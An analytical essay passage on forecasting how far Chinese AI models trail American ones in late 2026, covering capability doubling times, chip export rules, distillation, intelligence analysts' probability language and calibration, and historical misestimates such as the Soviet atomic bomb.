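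The seven months from April to November are also only an upper limit on the lag at the level of Mythos Preview, because K3.1 Pro passed that level and reached that of Mythos 5 in a single release. A forecaster who names a model as the threshold should name the version, because models can change between tests. Anthropic gave UK AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview after the first tests, and that version became the first model to complete both of the institute's older cyber ranges.

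### The same lag can be a larger gap

Even if the lag *L* stays about the same, as UK AISI found in December, the difference in ability grows when the doubling time *d* falls, because the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power of *L*/*d*. In 2025 METR put the doubling time on mainly software tasks at about seven months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at about 3.6 months.

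| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

If the best American model can handle 27-hour tasks, the top of METR's November range, a rival eight months behind would manage about 12 hours if task length doubles every seven months, and under six if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the rival halved its lag to four months while the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, it would still manage tasks slightly less than half as long as the American model's.

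In hacking, China's lag may have shortened while the leader's advantage grew. UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, while its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7. Using the midpoint of each lag range, the leader's advantage rose from a factor of 2 to about 2.3. The shorter lag is therefore poor evidence that China is catching up. These figures don't show that China fell further behind either, because the ranges are wide and the two doubling-time estimates partly cover the same period.

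These ratios measure task length, and a model that can complete tasks five times as long is not necessarily five times as dangerous. The ratios also may not apply outside software. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

A follower can stay a fixed time behind an accelerating leader only by accelerating too. If the leader doubles its rate of progress and the follower's rate stays the same, the follower needs two months to cover what the leader now does in one, so every month of faster progress adds a month to the lag. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times.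 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the testers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure. If it is roughly right, and other American companies sped up too, Chinese developers could only have held their position by speeding up as well.

### Chips, distillation and research skill

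A forecast depends on how China reached its current level of AI capability. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split that capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. They consider what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down. China would catch up if it relied on homegrown progress, but if it relied on American models, it would slow down too, and the lag might hardly change.

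Chip supply is the part that Washington can most easily restrict. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply American chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That threshold is a little over a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024. The article also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3.

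Moonshot now expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. A longer interval raises the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release as the last, because a company's best model falls further behind until its successor comes out. If a model is *L* months behind on release and the next one follows *R* months later, the lag averages *L* + *R*/2 over that period. Lengthening the interval from six months to twelve therefore adds three months to the average. China's overall lag would grow by less if another Chinese company released a strong model in between.

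Distillation is harder to restrict, and its effect is harder to measure. In their advisory of 8 September, the three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web. Anthropic disclosed that month that it had intercepted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude, which it linked to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). In February it had counted 16 million. Even if every accusation is correct, these totals measure only how much the companies copied, and an analyst needs to know how much that improved their models.

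Officials and people close to the Chinese industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes it is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Each view serves its side's interests, since the official's supports tighter controls and the other makes Chinese developers look less reliant on copying.

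Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that the practice is widespread. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model. Neither the documents nor test scores settle which side is right. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for US models, uses Epoch's index to put the American lead at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It concedes that "convergence does not establish causation" and that some of the Chinese gains came from real engineering.

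The two views lead to different forecasts if American companies manage to stop distillation. Suppose the lag is five months and Chinese developers would keep a share *f* of their present pace without American answers. They would match today's best American model after 5/*f* months. For the best American model of a year from now, the lag would be

(5 + 12)/*f* − 12

If distillation is one factor among several, *f* might be 0.8, and these lags would be about 6 and 9 months. If it is the main cause, *f* might be 0.5, and the lags would be about 10 and 22 months. The values of *f* are invented, but they show that the disagreement about distillation matters much more for a forecast about late 2027 than for one about the spring.

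Distillation is unlikely to stop completely in the near future. Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, according to Constantin (2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Developers can also reuse old answers, so models released in early 2027 may still benefit from those collected in 2026.

Research skill is the hardest of the three to observe, and chip restrictions may even encourage it. While its larger GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, the restrictions will have held Z.ai back less than its chip count would suggest.

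### From six months to nine

The estimates in circulation in autumn 2026 appear to disagree more than they do.

| Who and when | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jake Sullivan, October | About six months | Overall judgement, explained mainly by access to chips |
| DeepSeek researchers, October | Three to six months now, nine if distillation ends completely | Internal company estimate, leaked to the press |
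| Ahmed, November | Up to nine months | Forecast of the effect of chip and distillation curbs |
| Epoch AI | Six to seven months | Test scores of open-weight models, cyber tasks only |
| UK AISI, December | About five months | Three cyber ranges, from Mythos 5 to K3.1 Pro's open weights |

Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard audience on 5 October that the American lead was probably "somewhere in the order of six months or so". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he said China makes only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. The November rule targets remote access, so part of the basis for his estimate may already be out of date. At the same event, Bajraktari, who heads SCSP, called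 the race increasingly "neck and neck" but gave no figure.

The nine-month figure appears to come from DeepSeek. The day before Ahmed's article, The News International reported that the company's researchers expected their lag to grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. An analyst who quotes the figure without that condition presents DeepSeek's worst case as its expectation. The researchers estimated their present lag at three to six months, which is compatible with Sullivan's estimate.

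DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had sounded more pessimistic in July. Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang put China's AI industry six to 18 months behind the US, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent. His estimate and his researchers' overlap only at six months, which suggests that even people inside a leading Chinese company have no settled way of measuring the gap.

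The Epoch figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK AISI figure concern different models. The best open-weight model Barry covered was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence of how far open models had come by the end of the year.

### Conditions and warning signs

An analyst who does not know whether distillation will continue can forecast both cases and combine them. Take a Chinese match, by 1 July 2027, for the best American model of 1 December 2026. Suppose the analyst thinks this has an 80 per cent chance if distillation continues and a 20 per cent chance if it ends, and sees a 30 per cent chance that it will end. The overall probability is

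0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The single figure of 62 per cent does not show how much the forecast depends on whether the American companies shut out distillation. If the original assessment gives a figure for each case, a reader who learns in January that they have done so can switch to 20 per cent without waiting for a new assessment.

The analyst should also choose the signs to watch before they appear, because it is easy to explain away an inconvenient event afterwards. The autumn reporting suggests several:

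| Sign to watch | Effect on the forecast lag |
|---|---|
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 | Shorter, since an insider said the chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot rents large clusters in Europe, as it is trying to do | Shorter, because Kimi K4 could arrive before mid-2027 |
| Z.ai trains a leading model in its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips | Shorter, and less sensitive to export controls |
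| Google and Meta also block distillation | Longer, though perhaps only after several months |
| American models make another jump like that of April 2026 | Longer, unless Chinese developers speed up too |

Several of these changes came at almost the same time, so their effects will be hard to separate. GLM-5.5 is a partial exception. Z.ai had planned to release it in November, and a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. The safeguards were therefore having some effect before the chip rule could have done much.

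### Checking assumptions and rival hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach analysts set procedures, called structured analytic techniques, for this kind of reasoning. A 2004 law requires US agencies to use alternative analysis, and the US government's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes a dozen techniques, including lists of warning signs like the one above. The agencies do not make public how often analysts apply them to AI.

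In a key assumptions check, analysts write down everything that must be true for a judgement to hold, then ask how confident they are in each item and what could undermine it. For the forecast that added four to seven months to April, the list would include the assumptions that Chinese developers will continue to publish weights, can rent chips abroad, and can obtain answers from American models. By the end of November, the last two were in doubt. An agency that reused the lag for a forecast about 2027 without repeating the check would have missed this.

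Analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed, is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they already prefer. They set out the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, and look for evidence that counts against each hypothesis. Applied to the question of why China kept pace in 2026, a simple version might look like this:

| Evidence | Mainly distillation | Mainly own research | Mainly foreign chips |
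|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Safeguards against distillation delayed GLM-5.5 | Fits | Against | Against |
| K3.1 Pro hacks well, although Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Kimi K3 | Fits | Against | Fits |

The exchange count is the most striking evidence, but it doesn't help separate the hypotheses, since a company with excellent researchers and plenty of chips might still copy its rivals. Some evidence counts against each explanation, which favours the view that several causes worked together. Analysts could reasonably dispute some of the entries. For example, the entry on the GLM-5.5 delay relies on one anonymous source, who said the safeguards were only part of the reason.

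The evidence that such techniques improve forecasts is weak. The RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that American agencies had made little effort to test them. In a small sample of intelligence papers, the ones that used the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, which is useful but does not make their forecasts more accurate.

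Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) ran a more direct test in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. They trained some intelligence analysts in the competing hypotheses method and compared them with colleagues without that training, on a problem with a known correct answer. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. The problem was artificial and the training recent, so experienced users might do better on a real case. A written table of hypotheses also lets a reviewer see where an analyst went wrong, a benefit the experiment did not measure.

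Simple arithmetic helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 per cent. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, so analysts in the five countries would gain most from it if each wrote down a probability before seeing the others' drafts.

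## Wording the uncertainty and agreeing it among allies

Once analysts have settled on a probability, they usually express it to their readers in words. In a March 1951 estimate, American analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled that the head of the State Department's planning staff later asked him what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. One had meant 20 per cent, another 80, and the others something in between.

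Kent drew up a scale of five phrases, each with fixed odds. Colleagues who preferred ordinary language resisted it. He nicknamed them the poets, and he gave up hope of an official vocabulary. At least three of the Five Eyes countries now have an official scale close to the one he wanted.

### One word, several ranges

The American scale appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The British scale, called the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). For Canada, the table uses the scale from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat activity related to the Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022).

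| United States | United Kingdom | Canada (cyber agency, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, up to about 5% | Almost no chance, 1–9% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 10–24% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 25–39% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, 40–59% |
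| Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 60–74% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 75–89% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% or more | Almost certainly, 90–99% |

"Unlikely" covers a range of 25 percentage points in American usage, but only ten in British usage. Suppose an American, a British and a Canadian analyst agree that a Chinese developer has a 42 per cent chance of matching a given American model by July. The American would call this "unlikely", the Briton "a realistic possibility" and the Canadian "a roughly even chance", so someone comparing their papers would wrongly think they disagreed. A reader could also miss a real disagreement, because an American and a British analyst could both write "unlikely" when the American's estimate is 44 per cent and the Briton's is 26.

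Kent had already noticed that a reader who sees "unlikely" may stop thinking about a serious event, even though a 30 per cent chance of it deserves attention.

Usage varies within countries too. Canada's assessment office has used a separate set of numbers in internal drafts, with "almost certain" at nine chances in ten, which is "very likely" on the American scale. The Canadian cyber agency lists "possibly" among its probability terms, but its 2022 chart gives no range for it.

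Australia's and New Zealand's assessment offices do not appear to have published a comparable scale, so the best public evidence comes from their terrorism threat levels. When Australia raised its level to "probable" in August 2024, the head of its domestic security service said this meant a more than 50 per cent chance of an attack or attack planning within twelve months. New Zealand has defined its "low" level to mean that an attack is a "realistic possibility". On the British scale that phrase means 40 to 50 per cent, which is presumably much higher than New Zealand intends.

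A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of American assessments claimed in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage followed the directive's framework, and that most analysts just write "likely" or "unlikely". That is one person's experience, but it is a reason not to read a precise probability range into every "likely" in an American assessment.

### Why confidence is a separate statement

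Analytic confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a probability are, not how likely the event is. Someone who has tested a coin and found it fair can say with high confidence that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Someone who has no idea whether a Chinese laboratory has finished training a model might also answer 50 per cent, but with very low confidence.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. AI's complexity and volatility will often lower that rating. Analysts also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where they can, what would reduce it.

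An invented example shows how a likely event can go with low confidence. Analysts want to know whether a Chinese developer has already trained, but not released, a model that is better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers finish models before they release them, and several Chinese companies are working on successors, so the analysts put the chance at 65 per cent. They might write:

A Chinese developer likely has an unreleased model that is better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro. We have low confidence in this judgement because it relies on past release schedules, and we have no reporting from inside the companies.

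The second sentence means that new evidence could change the estimate substantially. If the agency recruited an engineer at one of the companies, that person's report might raise the probability to 95 per cent or cut it to 15. For the estimate to be 65 per cent today, the analysts must give the first outcome a 62.5 per cent chance, because 0.625 × 95 + 0.375 × 15 = 65. With high confidence, they would expect the same report to move the figure by only a few points. The word "likely" alone gives an official no reason to wait, but "low confidence" may persuade them to pay for more collection before acting.

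ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. In January 2025 the CIA combined the two in one sentence when it said publicly that it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. A hurried reader could easily have taken "low confidence" to mean that the CIA thought a research-related origin unlikely.

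Agencies also need to explain their confidence levels. The National Intelligence University, which teaches American intelligence officers, lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Partly because of that estimate, Congress passed a law in 2004 that requires reviewers to check whether agencies properly express the uncertainty in their judgements.

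### How readers interpret the words

Experiments since Kent have mostly confirmed his worry. *Quantifying the qualities of language* describes an early study, classified until 2007, in which military airmen gave widely differing numbers for the same probability terms. The airmen were a small group with similar training, so a mixed readership of ministers, officials and executives would probably differ even more.

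Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers interpret its terms as intended. In a 2019 online experiment, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American terms on 924 members of the public. Some saw the official range in brackets after each term, such as "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click on a link to the full table or hover over a term to see its range, and a control group got no guidance. The control group's interpretations matched the official range 32 per cent of the time. Brackets raised this to 66 per cent, while the link and the hover text made little difference. Officials who read assessments every week may do better.

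Senior readers have made the same mistake with serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners thought the chance of success was about 30 per cent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement.

If numerical ranges in brackets work so well, agencies could print them in their reports. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages into two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA history of the episode. Under the British guidance, words are preferable because figures such as 55 per cent look too precise for judgements that mostly do not come from quantitative data. A range in brackets largely meets that objection. It would also suit a text by several countries, whose readers cannot otherwise know which national scale the wording follows.

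### How accurate the forecasts turn out to be

A shared vocabulary helps little if the probabilities behind it are wrong. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) is the most thorough public check on a Five Eyes assessment office. It covers the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat from March 2005 to December 2011. The division's 15 analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, but the finished reports did not include them.

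The researchers began with 3,881 judgements. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had a number. They excluded forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, which left 1,514. Two specialists from outside the division determined what had happened. They agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

The forecasts were very accurate. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50 per cent. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where zero is perfect. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of all events in the set that occurred, would have scored 0.24. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

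The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. The correction that best fitted the data would raise a forecast of 75 per cent to about 92. It cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction, since it would make an overconfident office's errors worse.

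About a fifth of the forecasts with a numerical probability had outcomes too ambiguous to score, often because the analyst had not defined the event clearly. When the researchers included these with partial scores, the average Brier score rose only to 0.090. Another 16 per cent of the unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" that were too vague to be given a probability, and counting these as 50 per cent gave a score of 0.097. The result therefore holds when the excluded forecasts are counted. The researchers' larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts and also found good calibration and underconfidence.

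How far the result carries over to AI is less clear. The Canadian analysts were specialists forecasting political events in regions they had studied for years, mostly within about a year. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* gives reason to doubt that technology is equally predictable. Of 40 breakthroughs that the magazine *Technology Review* had predicted, only four exceeded $10 billion in sales. But that test measured commercial success over ten to fifteen years, so it is only loosely comparable with a forecast of a model's abilities next spring.

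Other security officials do much worse when they answer quickly. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 63,000 probability judgements from 1,894 officials, most of them military officers, at four defence colleges. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true about 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Using words instead of numbers made no meaningful difference to their overconfidence.

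The two results are compatible. Friedman measured individual intuition in a survey of 30 to 40 questions on many subjects, while the Canadian forecasts were made by specialists and reviewed by their managers and colleagues. For a judgement about Chinese AI, the Canadian record is the better guide if several people who understand model training have argued over a draft, and Friedman's survey is the better guide if a senior official without that background is giving an opinion in a meeting.

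Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence did somewhat better, scoring 0.274 against 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). They would still have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

### Agreeing a text

Review by colleagues can improve a forecast, but it can also hide disagreement, as it did on Kent's board. In the United States, ODNI requires analysts to tell readers when agencies differ significantly, and a National Intelligence Estimate can record a dissent and name the dissenting agency. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee works towards a text that all its members accept, so disagreement is more likely to appear as softer wording. The British method gives ministers a clearer answer, but they may never learn that the experts disagreed.

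The American method works only if the agencies take part. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, which reduced the number of papers that combined the agencies' views. One official told them that the CIA had recently resumed co-authoring some papers. They do not mention AI, but a combined view of Chinese AI without the CIA would lack input from the agency that recruits human sources.

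The five governments have not published a procedure for agreeing a joint text. Presumably one agency writes a draft and the others propose changes until all are willing to sign. Suppose five agencies put the chance of some Chinese advance at 35, 45, 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The average is 58 per cent, or "likely" on the American and British scales, but two agencies think the advance will probably not happen. All five can accept the word "could", but it would be equally true at 5 per cent. The June 2026 statement on AI avoided this difficulty by giving no probabilities.

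Restrictions on secret material make agreement harder. The agency that obtains a report normally controls who else may see it and whether it can be published. The United States marks some reports for Americans only, and a country outside the Five Eyes may set its own conditions on a report it shares. An American drafter may therefore have evidence for a sentence but be unable to show it to a New Zealand colleague. The colleague then has to trust the American, insist on weaker wording or leave the sentence out.

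Judgements lose more detail when officials prepare them for publication. For the invented judgement about an unreleased Chinese model, officials would first remove anything that might expose a source. They might then remove the company's name for legal or diplomatic reasons, and the confidence statement because it reveals what the agencies do not know. The published sentence might be "Adversaries may already have more capable models than those they have released." This is consistent with the original, but readers could not infer the 65 per cent, the low confidence or the reasoning from it.

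In its assessment for 2025–2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) says it gives as much justification as it can while protecting classified sources. Kent's office took a cruder precaution when officials demanded figures on weapons that a foreign state had not yet built, printing a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated the numbers from the caveats.

### Iraq and the shared source

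The estimates of Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003 show the damage that can follow when caveats disappear and allies rely on the same evidence. In a classified estimate of October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. They prefaced this figure with the caveat that "we have little specific information on Iraq's CW [chemical weapons] stockpile". The public paper released the same month kept an estimate of a few hundred tonnes but dropped the caveat. It also removed many uses of "we judge" and did not name the agencies that disagreed. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that these changes had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

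Britain published its own dossier in September 2002. An inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough, and that officials had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified. The inquiry found no evidence of deliberate distortion.

The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came largely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed reports to the United States and Britain, but American officers could not interview him properly before the war. His account was false. The Americans counted other sources as support, including one that the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator. Butler's inquiry concluded that the reports from an allied service on Iraqi production of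 biological agents were seriously flawed. American and British assessments had appeared to confirm each other, although both depended heavily on Curveball.

Australia depended even more on its allies, which supplied nearly all the intelligence its analysts used on Iraq's weapons. Philip Flood, a former head of Australia's assessment office, led the Australian inquiry and described the evidence as "thin, ambiguous and incomplete". He found that Australian analysts had been more cautious than American and British analysts, but had not challenged the assumptions they shared hard enough. An Australian judgement that Iraq had such weapons was some evidence that another group of analysts found the reports credible, but hardly any evidence of a new source.

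A simplified example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a claim is true, and then learns of a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 30:70 to 90:70, which is a probability of 56 per cent. Five independent reports of the same quality would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the probability to 99 per cent. If all five agencies have read the same report, the probability is still 56 per cent, but a reader who treats the agencies as five independent sources will put it at 99 per cent.

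Allies can resist a shared error. In a 2020 article, Alan Barnes argued that Canadian analysts had largely judged Iraq's weapons correctly, although they saw much of the same allied reporting. Barnes had led the division that he and Mandel later studied, so he was defending his own unit's work. But the Canadian case shows that allies can reach different conclusions from the same intelligence, and Ottawa's disagreement was arguably more informative than its agreement would have been.

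For AI, a source that the agencies share is more likely to be a developer or a testing body than a defector. All five could base their view of Chinese progress on Anthropic's account of distillation, or on the joint tests by CAISI and UK AISI. Separate tests with different tasks, or an agency's own experience with the models, would be better confirmation. A joint text could help readers by stating how many separate lines of evidence support it, without revealing what they are.

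### Pressure towards alarm and towards reassurance

Agencies get more blame for missing a threat than for warning about one that never arrives. If a missed threat costs an agency *M* in blame and a false alarm costs it *F*, the agency protects itself by warning whenever the probability exceeds

*F* / (*M* + *F*)

If missing a threat does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, an agency should warn whenever it puts the chance of the threat above 10 per cent. This can be sensible for readers too, since a hospital should prepare for a damaging attack that has a 10 per cent chance of happening. But an analyst misleads readers by calling that chance "likely" so that someone acts. Agencies also tend to get more money when governments worry about the threats they work on, so cyber security agencies have an interest in making governments worry about AI.

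Past errors can push analysts further towards alarm. Butler found signs that British analysts had overreacted to earlier mistakes, with a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom. An agency caught out by the fast rise of Chinese models in 2026 could overreact in the same way in 2027. The officials Friedman studied leaned towards alarm even without a budget at stake. Statements they considered 90 per cent likely were true much less often than that, and they misjudged these statements by more than those they considered 10 per cent likely.

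Pressure to reassure usually comes from someone who wants to defend a policy or promise. A president who has promised to keep America ahead in AI, for example, would like to hear that it is ahead. Analysts may anticipate such wishes without an order. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after it had contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. Her office accused them of politicising intelligence. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and revoked security clearances have taught analysts to keep quiet. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) mentions a survey in which CIA analysts worried that political influence was compromising their objectivity. There is no public evidence that officials have changed a judgement about foreign AI for political reasons,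 but the analysts who assess foreign AI work in the same agencies.

ODNI's standards address both pressures. Analysts must not shape an assessment to support a particular policy, and should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. They must consider other explanations, which is a check on alarm, and explain any change from earlier judgements, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome conclusion quietly. An analyst who suspects political interference can complain to an ombudsman at ODNI, normally after trying their own agency's procedures. The ombudsman operates independently and can open an inquiry, but reports to a senior ODNI official, so the process protects analysts less well against pressure from the top of ODNI.

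Britain created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in 2005, after the Butler inquiry. The Joint Intelligence Organisation says the PHIA team maintains standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government. Those standards require analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. That rule would be useful for a paper on Chinese AI, where the argument could depend heavily on an assumption about unreleased models.

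It is uncertain how well such rules work. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that they are based more on the opinions of respected insiders than on systematic testing, and that some may make analysis worse. It is also difficult to check whether analysts follow them. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises a study by Marcoci and colleagues in which single reviewers applied the American standards unreliably, and a dependable rating required at least three reviewers.

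Scoring forecasts against outcomes with a Brier score would penalise an agency for exaggerating a threat as well as for playing it down. Friedman reports that American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. The Canadian division collected it by writing numbers in internal drafts and having outsiders check them later, so its finished reports never had to show a percentage.

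## Past estimates of foreign technology that were too slow or too fast

Few intelligence agencies have published scores like the Canadian division's. Most of what outsiders know about how agencies misjudge foreign technology comes from estimates that governments declassified decades later. In the two best-documented cases, American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came, and then expected the Soviet Union to have at least 35 times as many long-range missile launchers as it did. The evidence that any agency made a wrong forecast is much weaker for three other cases that people cite: a Huawei phone, Soviet cybernetics and a Japanese computer project.

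### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Thirteen months earlier, the CIA's director had told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 and most probable in mid-1953. The test came ten months before the earlier date and about 46 months before the most probable one.

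| Estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date | Months until the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 34 |
| CIA, June 1947 | January 1950 | None given | 27 |
| CIA, December 1947 | 1951 | 1953 or later | 20 |
| CIA, July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 13 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee, July 1948 | January 1951 | January 1954 | 13 |
| US agencies jointly, July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 2 |

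Analysts most accurately estimated when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb when they had the least evidence. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that they had hardly any evidence in 1946, and that further work only moved their estimate towards 1953.

Many of them were physicists and engineers from the American bomb project who had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. Soviet secrecy made that impossible, so they relied on the country's supply of uranium ore, which they thought they could measure. Britain and the United States had bought up nearly all the known high-grade ore elsewhere, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own.

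Analysts received good evidence against this assumption in the winter of 1946–47. A chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making extremely pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from ore. The factory was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. That was enough calcium to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have used up its uranium reserves, which analysts put at 2,200 tons, in about three years. The analysts decided that the Soviet programme must be in trouble, rather than that their figure for reserves was too low. In 1948 they raised their estimate of the reserves, and with it their forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union would have by 1955, but they did not change their predicted date for the first bomb.

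The analysts also got the starting date of the first Soviet reactor wrong. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at most a very small reactor, like the one American scientists first ran in December 1942, 31 months before the United States tested a bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb 32 months later.

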